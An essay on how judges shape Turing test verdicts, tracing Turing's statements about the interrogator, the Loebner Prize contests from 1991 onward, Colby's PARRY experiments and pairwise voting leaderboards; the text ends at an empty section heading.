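# What Turing test contests show about AI evaluations that depend on their judges

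## The imitation game, its judges and pairwise voting

In the Turing test, a human judge converses by text with hidden parties and decides which are human and which are machines. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game, hoping to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with one that people could settle by experiment. Public contests began in 1991 and ran for almost three decades. University researchers then took up the test to study large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. These models are also evaluated by a related method, on websites where members of the public compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. All these methods rely on human judgment, so every result depends partly on the judges, and it has always been difficult to tell how much.

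### Turing's two statements about the judge

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts with a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator tries to work out from their typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but she gains nothing by typing that she is the real woman, since the man can type the same. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice. Almost everything else is allowed, including deception. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition problem arrives after half a minute and is wrong by a hundred.

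Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A judge who guessed between the two parties would be right half the time, so an interrogator at that 70 per cent limit would still do better than chance.

Commentators disagree about whether Turing meant this as a pass mark. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised several of the later contests, treat it as one in *Can machines think?* (2015), where a machine passes if interrogators fail to make the right identification in more than 30 per cent of its five-minute tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the numbers as part of the forecast only, and regards the percentage and the time limit as adjustable settings of the test. The philosopher Jack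 Copeland (2004), introducing Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing*, takes the scoring rule from the parlour game, so that the machine's success is measured against the man's. Copeland's reading has a practical advantage because the judges are also tested on an all-human game. Gullible judges would be fooled more often by the man too, so the comparison would partly correct for their gullibility.

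In 1950, Turing did not specify who counts as an average interrogator. He came closer in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), where a jury replaces the lone interrogator and the machine must deceive a considerable proportion of it. *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* (Shah and Warwick, 2016) quotes the broadcast's requirement that jurors be people "who should not be expert about machines". Each jury has to judge quite a number of times, and the hidden party is occasionally a person, because Turing feared that jurors would otherwise answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. In her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) attributes the motive to embarrassment, since nobody likes to have been fooled by a machine. The precaution would be justified even without that motive, because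 a juror who always said "machine" would score 100 per cent if every hidden party were a machine, but 50 per cent if half were people.

Turing also sounded more cautious on the radio. He had earlier predicted that computers would take fifty years to reach the 70 per cent figure. According to Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum, he now expected it to take at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two predictions apply different standards, so they need not conflict, but they show how much the expected result depends on the terms of the questioning.

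Both statements make the kind of judge part of the test. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) connects them by reading the "average" interrogator of 1950 as the juror of 1952 who is not an expert about machines. One can write the quantity in the forecast as p(M, H, J, t), the probability that a judge from population J correctly tells machine M from hidden human H after t minutes. If an organiser replaces passers-by with computer scientists as judges, J changes, and p may change even though the program is the same. The judge effect is the part of a verdict that would change if a different judge gave it. Turing had already written in 1948 that seeing intelligence in a thing depends partly on the observer.

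In a 2008 contest conversation printed by Shah and Warwick, a judge asked a hidden teenage girl whether she preferred badgers or squirrels. She replied that it depended on the circumstances, as badgers were rather aggressive and protective of their homes. The judge decided she was a British man in his twenties. Years later, a professor who read the same transcript thought she was not human, while a second professor agreed with the judge. Better evidence than this anecdote comes from *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), in which 50 people read transcripts of Turing tests that others had conducted. The readers agreed with the original judge's verdict 68 per cent of the time, whereas two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

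### The Loebner Prize, two formats and two errors

Much of the practical record of Turing tests comes from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that Hugh Loebner sponsored and launched in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. The first round took place in Boston in 1991, before judges with no computing expertise, and the last in 2019. Each year the most human-seeming program won a modest sum, whether or not it had deceived anybody. Larger awards, for a program that judges could not tell from a person, went unclaimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that leading AI researchers thought the contest an embarrassment to the field, and that it was widely accepted that entrants built their programs only to win the yearly prize. The contest was probably a poor measure of progress in AI, but among sources from before the age of language models, it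 is one of the best records of what judges do.

Contests have used two formats. In the simultaneous comparison test, which Turing proposed in 1950, the judge questions two hidden parties side by side. In the one-to-one test, which he proposed with a jury in 1952, the judge questions one hidden party at a time. Some papers call the one-to-one test viva voce. Shah says in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) that she gave it this name in her doctoral thesis. Turing had used the phrase in 1950, when he remarked that oral examiners already play the game with one player left out, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". According to Shah, practical tests up to 2003 used the one-to-one format.

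In a one-to-one test, the judge compares the hidden party with their own idea of how people talk, which differs from judge to judge. In a side-by-side test, the judge can compare it with a real person's answer to the same question. Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, expected simultaneous comparison to be harder on the machine for this reason. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* argues that it is also fairer, because a judge inclined to see a mind in anything that chats will be inclined to see one in both parties, and over enough trials this bias should cancel out. However, splitting five minutes between two conversations leaves about half the time for each, and a judge who finds one party amusing may neglect the other.

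A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The ELIZA effect is mistaking a machine for a human. It is named after a simple rule-based chatbot of the 1960s whose users credited it with understanding and empathy. Psychologists and critics of AI often use the term more broadly, for any habit of reading mental states into simple programs, but in the contest literature it means this mistake. The opposite mistake, taking a hidden human for a machine, is called the confederate effect, because "confederate" is one of the contests' words for the hidden human.

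How the two errors relate depends on the format and the score sheet. If the judge must say which of two parties is the human, a wrong answer makes both errors at once. Shah and colleagues print such a case from 2012. The human chatted about superhero films and taking the train. The program said that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning and that the neighbours probably wanted to cut the animal's throat. The judge marked the program as human and the person as a machine. Other judges at the same event, who could mark each party separately, called both human. In a one-to-one test, each verdict can contain only one of the errors, and a judge can make fewer of one by making more of the other. Someone who calls nearly everything a machine will almost never mistake a program for a person (the ELIZA effect) but will constantly mistake people for programs (the confederate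 effect), without being any better at telling them apart. A contest that reports only how often its programs fooled people therefore omits how often its judges mistook people for programs, which readers also need to know to assess the judges.

It has also left out the hidden human, who sets the standard the machine has to meet. Turing wanted this player to help the judge, but organisers have usually asked for less. At the Royal Society tests of 2014, Warwick and Shah told hidden humans simply to be themselves and not to reveal who they were, and offered no payment or other incentive to do it well. The instructions for the 2012 tests also asked them not to help the machines by sounding machinelike. Proudfoot notes that organisers can make the machine's task easier or harder by choosing a hidden human of a different age or command of the language. Passing for a distracted person typing in a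 second language is a weaker result than being indistinguishable from a fluent adult who is trying hard to be recognised as human.

### Voting for the better answer

Pairwise voting sites are the modern counterpart of the imitation game, except that both hidden players are models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, a user types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote them. The site combines a large number of these pairwise votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength score. As in Turing's game, the same person asks the questions and judges the answers.

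Unlike a pairwise vote, a Turing test verdict can be shown to be right or wrong, because the organiser can check who was typing. Whether the machine thinks is a separate question and still disputed. In pairwise voting, if 60 voters in 100 prefer one answer, the other 40 have not made a mistake. It is possible to check whether an answer is true or whether its code runs, but the site asked voters a different question, which was which answer was better.

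The judge effect is easier to identify in a Turing test than on a leaderboard because Turing test judges have error rates. With enough hidden humans in the contest, an organiser can tell whether a program was convincing or the judges were careless or over-suspicious. Leaderboard voters can only be compared with each other, and their tastes become part of the model's score. Separating the effect of those tastes from the rest of the score requires an outside standard, and whoever chooses that standard has to defend the choice.

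### Three ways a judge can matter

The judge effect can be divided into the effects of the judge's expertise, expectations, and response to the other party's personality.

Expertise is what the judge knows that is relevant to the verdict. In a Turing test, this means knowing how programs work and where they tend to fail, as well as what people can and cannot do. Rathi and colleagues argue that a successful interrogator needs accurate mental models of both in order to ask questions that people and machines would answer differently. Their own data offer little support for this, since how much transcript readers said they knew about language models did not predict their accuracy. This is weak evidence, however, because the knowledge was self-reported and readers of a finished transcript cannot ask the probing questions an expert would think of. Research on lie detection has found something similar.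 Shah and Warwick point to studies in which experienced police investigators were no better than lay people at spotting deception, but were readier to call a statement deceptive. In a Turing test, expertise of this kind would lead judges to mistake fewer programs for people (the ELIZA effect) but more people for programs (the confederate effect), with no gain in overall accuracy.

Judges start with expectations about how machines and people sound and how many of each they will meet. Turing's rule that jurors should sometimes meet a real person is an attempt to manage these expectations. In the 2008 contest, some pairs consisted of two humans, and nobody had explicitly told the judges that such pairs existed. One judge who met such a pair mistook an international student for a machine. The student kept returning questions instead of answering them, and when the judge asked how he liked it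 in Reading, the town, he thought the question was about books. The judge's stated reason was that the student had "missed some questions". Perhaps judges who expect one machine per pair go looking for it. But other judges recognised both humans in such pairs, so the expectation cannot have been decisive by itself, and Shah and Warwick suggest that cultural difference played a part.

Response to personality is how the other party's manner, such as warmth, wit, rudeness or a good story, affects the verdict. Rathi and colleagues sorted the reasons judges gave and found that verdicts of "AI" tended to rest on unnatural replies, a lack of personality or an odd or overly formal tone, while verdicts of "human" tended to rest on an informal tone, a plausible social manner and a convincing backstory. Few of these have much to do with reasoning or knowledge. Stated reasons can be rationalisations,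 but a program's designer can still act on them. Turing allowed this, saying on the radio that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. When a program's manner fools a judge in a Turing test, the mistake can be counted as an error, but a pairwise vote for the more charming of two answers is valid.

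## Boston 1991: judges with no computing expertise

The first Loebner contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, in front of a live audience of 200. A committee that included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had spent almost two years planning it. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives the most critical account of the day. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was a referee in the room where the hidden humans sat. The contest's organiser, the psychologist Robert Epstein, gives his own account in a chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). The two men disagree about how many of the judges' mistakes the contest itself caused.

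### Rules that protected the programs

The committee expected any program to lose an open conversation very quickly, so it took what Epstein's chapter calls "great pains to protect the computers", including in its choice of judges. A newspaper advertisement asked for little beyond typing ability, and committee members interviewed the applicants to make sure none had special expertise in computer science. The ten judges were aged 19 to 48 and included a car mechanic, a teacher and a hypnotist. According to Discover (1992), the reasoning was that lay judges would not know how programs repeat people's words and dodge questions, and so could not be sure they weren't talking to a rather cryptic person.

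*Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that forty people answered the advertisement. At the interviews, prospective judges chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that had no wires running to it. When asked whether they had been talking to a person or a computer, over half said a person. The committee was therefore recruiting from a group that readily mistook a program for a person, at least on first acquaintance.

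The judges also had to keep to the topic posted on each terminal. The six programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, problems in romantic relationships, second-grade school topics and "whimsical conversation". The hidden humans' topics were Shakespeare and women's clothing. The judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

This last rule was hard to define. The committee and the referees tried testing each question by whether someone might ask it of a stranger in the next seat on a plane. A visitor to Washington might well ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. It sounded odd to ask whether there were many marmosets in Washington, but fine to ask whether there were many in the Washington zoo, except to one referee, who thought that question had strayed from the topic of the city.

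The same difficulty came up during the contest. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, a hidden human and a writer who knew a great deal about Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees worried that the question might not be about Shakespeare. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to discussing the plays. Probably none of the six programs could have done that, so a strict referee would have thrown out one of the most useful questions of the day.

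Shieber argues that limiting conversation to a narrow topic does not make it easier, just as Babbage's calculating engine would have been no easier to build if it only had to multiply even numbers. If so, the topic limits helped the programs less than the committee intended. The ban on guile probably helped them more, because it kept judges from asking the questions that would have exposed the programs.

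The committee had planned for ten terminals, four of them with hidden humans. Rented equipment failed, and after almost two hours of repairs the contest began with two hidden humans, the minimum the committee had announced to the judges. Shieber says the organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the press's deadlines. Epstein and colleagues say the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and Seibel says 14. The time stamps on the published excerpts fit the longer figures better. Ten judges had to use each terminal in turn, which would take 70 minutes at seven minutes each, but the excerpts span more than 100 minutes. Long pauses between rounds could also explain this.

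### The ranking and the line

Turing's design paired one machine with one human for each judge, which did not suit a contest between several programs. Each program would have competed only against its own human partner, and the committee saw no fair way to match the partners. So every judge talked to all eight hidden parties, one at a time, and then compared them on a single form.

On the form, each judge first ranked the terminals from least to most human-like. The program ranked most human-like on average won the annual prize of $1,500, so there would always be a winner. The judge then drew a line across the ranking, and every terminal on the more human-like side counted as judged "human". The line did not affect the prize, but the committee wanted it as a record of each judge's errors.

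On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's "whimsical conversation" program came third and won the prize. But when the judges drew a line between humans and computers, five of the ten placed Weintraub's program on the human side. Two did the same for the program on romantic relationships, and one for the program that imitated a seven-year-old. Three judges put Clay, one of the two humans, on the computer side.

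One newspaper headline read "Computer fools half of human panel", but that was true of only one of the six programs. The ten judges got eight of their 60 verdicts on programs wrong (13 per cent) and, on Shieber's count, three of their 20 verdicts on humans (15 per cent). Overall, they were right 69 times out of 80. They mistook people for machines at about the same rate as they mistook machines for people, and the numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything.

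The count of three is uncertain. In a 1992 letter that Shieber quotes, Epstein wrote that two judges had mistaken a human for a computer, and Seibel, who interviewed Clay, also gives the number as two. The count is three in Epstein's later chapter and in Discover. Seibel also reports that Clay came out as the most human, whereas Shieber and Epstein both name the other hidden human, Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing.

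At least one judge decided Clay was a machine, reasoning that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare", and several thought her replies too expert. This is the confederate effect (taking a hidden human for a machine), and here it came from the judges' idea of what people can remember. Somebody who knew a few actors or Shakespeare scholars might have found her less remarkable. Her answers also appeared on the screen in a single burst, which looked like computer output, while Weintraub's program typed letter by letter and went back to correct its own mistakes. It is unclear from the record whether her knowledge or the way her answers appeared counted for more.

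Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, happened to talk to Clay first. She told Seibel that she couldn't really tell whether Clay was a person or a program, because she had no idea yet how well a program could hold a conversation. She found the decision easier after a few exchanges with the simulated seven-year-old, which kept replying "I don't know" and "Acts are the way we make changes".

### Did the instructions cause some of the errors?

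The judges knew that at least two terminals had humans behind them and at least two had programs. Their instructions therefore required them to classify at least two terminals as human. Shieber noticed that once the equipment failed, leaving only two humans, one mistake could force another. A judge who followed the instructions and took Clay, one of the two humans, for a computer also had to take at least one program for a human. Mistaking a program for a human did not force a judge to reject a human, because the judge could accept both humans as well as the program. Shieber thought the requirement might explain one or two of the eight errors.

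Epstein replied in the 1992 letter that two of the ten judges had drawn the line after just one entry, despite the instructions. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the humans. Two judges had mistaken a human for a computer, so he argued that the instructions could have forced judges to mistake a computer for a human in at most two cases. Shieber found it hardly gratifying that judges had ignored their instructions, attributed the high rankings to the nature of Weintraub's program, and said that the two possible cases were exactly his point.

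Epstein had a better answer than the one he gave. The two judges who drew the line after one entry accepted only one terminal as human. (If they had meant one computer and seven humans, they would have mistaken programs for people at least ten times, more than the eight on record.) There were two humans, so each of these judges must have rejected at least one. But they had disregarded the minimum, so it cannot have forced them into a second mistake. If only two judges rejected a human, as Epstein wrote, they were these two, and the instructions forced no errors. If three judges did, the instructions could have forced one.

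Shieber's reasoning about the form is correct, and any organiser who announces a minimum should take it seriously, but it explains at most one error in eight in Boston. The ranking had no minimum, so the instructions can't explain why three judges thought a program was more human than a person.

### Why nobody could fault whimsy

Weintraub's program, sold as PC Therapist, held thousands of stock quotations and a few rules for rewording a judge's sentences and sending them back. In one exchange, a judge said that a poet's whimsy was not the same as most people's. The program put "How do you know you" in front of the whole sentence and returned it. Asked whether it was repeating things for laughs, it replied with an apology and the suggestion that perhaps it couldn't find its electronic organizer.

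When a judge asked the program on dry martinis what gin was made of, it replied that it wasn't sure. When the judge asked about food to go with a martini, it asked the judge to rephrase the question. The replies plainly showed that the program had no information about its subject. A judge could have read the same replies as teasing if they had come from the terminal labelled "whimsical conversation".

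Shieber points out that whimsy is a style of conversation, not a topic. A program presented as whimsical can ignore a question or talk nonsense and still be in character, so no reply can count against it. Now and then a random remark fits, and the judge takes this as a sign of a mind. Epstein reaches much the same conclusion in his chapter and admits that the program may have won for the wrong reasons. It simulated a jester, and people give jesters the same latitude they give small children and absent-minded professors. Eugene Goostman, a later contest program that posed as a 13-year-old boy, relied on similar latitude. For the 1992 contest, the committee favoured programs with clear subject matter.

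The judges could still have caught the program if the rules had allowed certain tests. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it himself. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber told him that the ban on trickery ruled this out, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the ban also ruled out. Dennett, who chaired the committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to drastically overestimate computer systems.

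San Martino told Seibel that she felt "Whimsical" really had a personality, and that she was a little sad to learn afterwards that it was not a person. Under the rules, she had little else to judge by.

Shieber thought that Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win, but he objected to the prize itself. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for human-powered flight. That task was just beyond the technology of the day, so a team was able to win the prize in 1977. An annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo's time, he suggested, would have gone to a man with big springs on his shoes, and the following year to a man with bigger springs. Flight would have seemed to make no progress while the useful work went on elsewhere. Shieber thought that AI was at a similarly early stage in 1991, so a yearly contest would reward tricks.

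Dennett conceded that people would learn little about AI from the prize for a long time, but thought they might learn something about social psychology. Shieber correctly answered that nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment. Topic, typing style and program quality all changed together from one terminal to the next, so the Boston results can show that judges erred but are weak evidence about why. A more careful test of the same trick had been done almost twenty years earlier.

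### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Shieber calls Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group built at Stanford in 1971. Colby was also behind the relationships program that fooled two judges in Boston. PARRY played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. It searched each message for phrases it could class as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and mistrust rose with both. The program then chose a ready-made reply based on the topic and the three variables. When it recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started a new one.

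Replies that don't fit the question would suggest a failure to understand if they came from most people, but in a paranoid patient they can pass for suspicion. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, recorded psychiatrists' comments as they interviewed PARRY by teletype. One psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?", and when the program answered "Shouldn't I be?", he or she remarked that the question hadn't worked too well. The same psychiatrist noticed that a later reply did not follow from the question, and supposed that the patient had become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. An evasive reply seemed "Common with paranoia in my experience."

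The psychiatrists in this first study did not know that one of their patients was a program. Eight of them each interviewed a paranoid hospital patient and a version of PARRY, and scored every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists scored the transcripts. Colby's group kept the program secret because a judge who knows about it starts asking questions designed to catch a machine instead of ordinary interview questions. A team member also helped PARRY, but not the patients, by correcting the interviewers' typing errors before passing on their messages.

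Colby and Hilf then ran the Turing-style experiment, which they reported in *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (1972). They mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, told them one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which. In the pair they print, the real patient believes the Hell's Angels have taken out a contract on the patient's life, and PARRY complains about crooked gambling at a racetrack. Forty-one psychiatrists replied, and 21 of them (51 per cent) were right.

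Colby and Hilf foresaw the objection that psychiatrists know patients but not computers, so they sent the same material to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society for computer scientists. Sixty-seven replied, and 32 (48 per cent) were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, but the samples were small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36 to 67 per cent, so they may have had some modest skill.

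*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a follow-up that makes the result look worse for the judges. Colby and Hilf built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. They sent transcripts to 200 more psychiatrists, and of the 69 who replied, 34 (49 per cent) correctly identified the machine. *Validation* (1974), Colby's draft book chapter on these experiments, concludes that when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

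Yet the psychiatrists had noticed that something was wrong. Colby and Hilf also asked this last group to rate the replies on particular qualities. For failure to understand language, the psychiatrists gave the random program an average of 2.83 and the real patients 0.51. They also rated the program's replies as clearly more bizarre and more disordered in thought. They didn't take these differences as a sign of a machine, probably because they could already explain strange replies by assuming that the speaker was ill. The Boston judges had a similar explanation for Weintraub's program, since the label on the terminal had led them to expect whimsy.

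In 1974 Weizenbaum published a parody announcing a program that simulated infantile autism. It never responded, which he said was exactly how an autistic patient would behave, and it could run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all." The parody is a fair criticism of the experiment in which judges had to identify the machine, because a silent typewriter might have done as well there as PARRY.

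The comparison with a typewriter that never answers is less fair to the rest of Colby's work. PARRY came in a strong and a weak version, and the psychiatrists who read transcripts in the first study rated the two differently. Of the 14 who saw the strong version, nine rated it more paranoid than the real patient and two rated it less so. Of the 19 who saw the weak version, three rated it more paranoid and 16 less. A silent typewriter could not produce that pattern. Colby's group concluded that judges are more useful for rating specific qualities than for identifying the machine. However, the group mainly wanted to improve the program, and the ratings showed where it fell short.

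### What an expert would have needed to know

Shieber writes that people widely recognised that computer experts could readily tell the Boston programs from the humans. The experts Seibel mentions all claimed to have known almost immediately. They may well have been right, given how often the programs repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped. But none of these experts served as a judge, so their accuracy was not measured, and people can easily feel certain when nobody will check their answers.

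The closest thing to a measurement of whether expertise mattered is 77 forms filled in by audience members who watched the conversations on large screens. Only five of the 77 called Weintraub's program human, although half of the official judges had done so, and only five called Clay a computer. Epstein compared the forms of people who claimed expertise in computer science with the rest and found no systematic difference. This suggests that lay people could tell these programs from humans quite well when they could watch and compare notes. It doesn't show that lay judges would do as well as experts when working alone, because the spectators could talk to one another and the official judges could not. One spectator who recognised ELIZA's tricks could have told everyone sitting nearby.

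Knowing how programs fail would certainly have helped the judges, and they could learn this without a degree. By the end of the afternoon, San Martino had worked out that she could recognize the programs because they repeated their answers and ignored her questions. The computer scientists of 1972 presumably knew what programs of the time could do, but they were reading interviews by psychiatrists who had had no reason to ask questions designed to expose a program. Weintraub's two suggestions at the press conference, by contrast, both required the judge to type something and read the reply.

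Recognising Clay as human required knowledge of people. A computer scientist who recognised every trick in ELIZA could still have doubted that anybody knew so much Shakespeare. Colby and colleagues had met a related problem in informal experiments, where ordinary judges could not tell a person who joked around or refused to answer straightforwardly from a program with a poor grasp of language.

Colby and Hilf suggested that the ideal judges of PARRY would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves. They added that the 1971 program would not pass such a test. In Boston, the committee turned such experts away when it interviewed prospective judges, and its rules would have stopped the experts from asking their best questions.

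## The Loebner Prize after 1991: changing judges, rules and hidden humans

The Loebner Prize ran under the same name until 2019, but its judges, rules and scoring kept changing, partly for administrative reasons. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reported nine locations in the contest's first 11 years. Daniel Dennett, who chaired the original committee, proposed that programs first pass tests of particular language skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Loebner refused, and the committee resigned. After that, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), a different institution ran each contest, with a new committee that had to start from scratch. Past winners accused Loebner of meddling, which he denied.

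### From set topics to open conversation

The third contest took place in San Diego in December 1993, with eight judges from the media. One was Ron Wolk, editor of the American schools newspaper Education Week, which printed excerpts and results in *Focus on Technology* the following month. Each judge talked with each of eight terminals twice, once for ten minutes and once for eight, and had to keep to a set topic, as in Boston. There were five people and three programs; the organisers had again promised at least two of each.

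Five of the eight judges mistook the person who discussed abortion for a program, and two mistook the person who discussed martial arts for one. At least seven of the 40 verdicts on people were therefore wrong. The newspaper mentions no judge who mistook a program for a person, although most of the mistakes in Boston had been of that kind.

The hidden humans' behaviour may explain much of this. In excerpts from conversations with two judges, the person discussing abortion agreed that it was murder, denied it, claimed to be pro-life, and finally admitted to being pro-choice and to deceiving the judge, because "I love a good argument". The last line printed, "I'm very proud of you. Tell me more", could have come from ELIZA. The person discussing martial arts wrote uncertain English and had to ask what "succinct" meant. The judges' favourite was a car enthusiast who gave detailed opinions on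 paint and suspension and had shown a 1970 Volkswagen for years.

In 1995 the organisers lifted the restriction on topics, and judges could ask trick questions or type gibberish. Jason Hutchens, who entered two programs in 1996, reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) that the programs did considerably worse than in previous years. He also notes that all the 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. The rules and the judges' expertise changed in the same year, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed to the drop.

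The transcripts show that free questioning could expose a program's limits. Joseph Weintraub's program won again, but when a judge asked it who Muddy Waters was, it replied with a saying about people who drink only water. Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994 under the old rules, gave his program the persona of a barely literate night cleaner, who could not be expected to read newspapers or watch prime-time television. The cleaner was in trouble at work over a stolen radio, and the program did well when judges asked about that. But it also swore at one judge, and when the judge objected, it could only answer "I don't know" and "Huh?"

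Two years later Loebner was again recruiting at least some judges without technical knowledge. In Salon's *Machine Language* (1997), a writer describes being the only hidden human in 1996, alongside five programs, and then a judge in 1997. Loebner told her that her inexperience could even be an advantage. Another judge asked every program whether it had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic. The writer did not want to trick the programs, and she grew fond of one called Barry Defacto, though she thought it neither the brightest nor the most convincing. It tied for third place among five programs, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Evaluating Conversations*. That ranking combined the scores of five judges, at least two of whom were looking for quite different things.

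### Percentages, ranks and ratings

At the 2000 contest, held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after 15, according to *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. Both figures were well above the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast. The philosopher James Moor, who ran the contest, thought it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled someone for five minutes.

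The extra ten minutes made little difference. Perhaps the judges had already asked what they needed to (one effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down), or were reluctant to change their first impressions.

The percentage of correct judgements also depends on the mix of hidden programs and people. Dartmouth had six programs and four people, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent in San Diego. Three of the four people at Dartmouth were each mistaken for a computer by at least one judge.

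The judges at the 2001 contest, held at London's Science Museum, included a cybernetics professor, a museum director, Loebner himself and a student, Lisa Jamieson, who represented the non-technical public. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) reports that Jamieson wondered whether the hidden humans were imitating computers to "double-bluff" her. Her suspicion was reasonable, because when a judge told one hidden human that they were making mistakes and asked if they were feeling OK, the person replied, "I need oil". Even so, the two hidden humans scored 24 and 19, while the winning program, ALICE, scored 14, according to results reproduced in a University of Miami handout. ALICE's creator, Richard Wallace, complained that judges who know they are looking for a robot ask aggressive questions.

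The 2002 contest in Atlanta ranked eight programs and two hidden people. LA Weekly reported that one of the people, Robby Garner, came eighth, behind six of the programs. Garner had twice won the prize as a programmer. The organiser, Neil Bishop, said that some hidden humans ranked well behind programs every year, although their instructions were to be themselves and talk as they would in a chat room. Participants complained to Salon of unclear rules and inconsistent judging.

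Under the 1991 rules, as Hutchens describes them, a program would have won the $100,000 grand prize if its median rank had been above that of at least one human. The published reports on the 2002 contest don't give medians, but six programs ranked ahead of Garner overall, so at least one would probably have met that standard. The grand prize went unclaimed in 2002.

At the University of Surrey in 2003, nine judges spent five minutes with each hidden party and scored it from 0 to 5, where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 "probably a human". The winning program, Jabberwock, averaged 1.928, according to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. The two hidden people averaged 3.867 and 3.667, both below "probably a human", and each received at least one score of 1. To examine these mistakes, Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, gave each of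 99 schoolchildren and undergraduates one of four transcripts from conversations that had produced surprising verdicts.

Two of the four conversations involved Judge 4, who had called the male hidden human definitely a machine and Jabberwock probably a human. Most readers disagreed with both verdicts. Of the 25 people who read the first conversation, only four agreed that the man was a machine, and 19 thought the judge was one. Of the 24 who read the second, 21 recognised Jabberwock as a machine. The other two mistaken judges had more support, since 19 of 31 readers and 10 of 19 also took the person for a machine. In one of these conversations, the female hidden human said she was assertive "To mask my insecurities", and when the judge asked about her areas of personal confidence, she replied "Words."

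The same contest therefore had at least one very unusual judge and two people who could sound mechanical to strangers. Shah and Henry chose the transcripts for their odd verdicts, so the readers' answers can't show how common either problem was. In *German chatty bot is 'most human'* (Twist, 2003), Lynne Hamill of the host university suggests that the mostly European judges may also have favoured European programs. Programs by entrants based in Germany took the first two places, but they may simply have been better.

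### Side-by-side tests and a falling top score

From 2004 to 2007, judges questioned a program and a person side by side for more than 20 minutes, according to *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009). The highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, so programs seemed to be getting worse. Huma Shah, who helped to organise the 2006 and 2008 contests, blamed the format instead. Judges had previously met programs one at a time for five minutes, and Jabberwock received its "probably a human" under those conditions.

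Her explanation is plausible for the change between 2003 and 2004, since a longer test with a real person for comparison should be harder for a program. It explains the fall from 48 to 28 less well, because by her own dating the side-by-side format was already in use when a judge awarded the 48. In 2006 Loebner also introduced a system that sent text to the judges one character at a time. Judges could then watch the other party type, which gave programs one more thing to imitate. The programs and judges had changed too. The top score was the highest of only 16, from four tests of each of four programs, so a single generous judge could have raised it. Shah was right that the scores don't show programs getting worse, but they don't isolate the effect of the format either.

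The 2008 organisers sent judges whole messages, but the contest later went back to sending them one letter at a time. In 2017 it switched to complete lines. An entrant explained in *turing test 2017 results* (2017) that this ended needless complications with timing and typing pace.

### Two panels on one day

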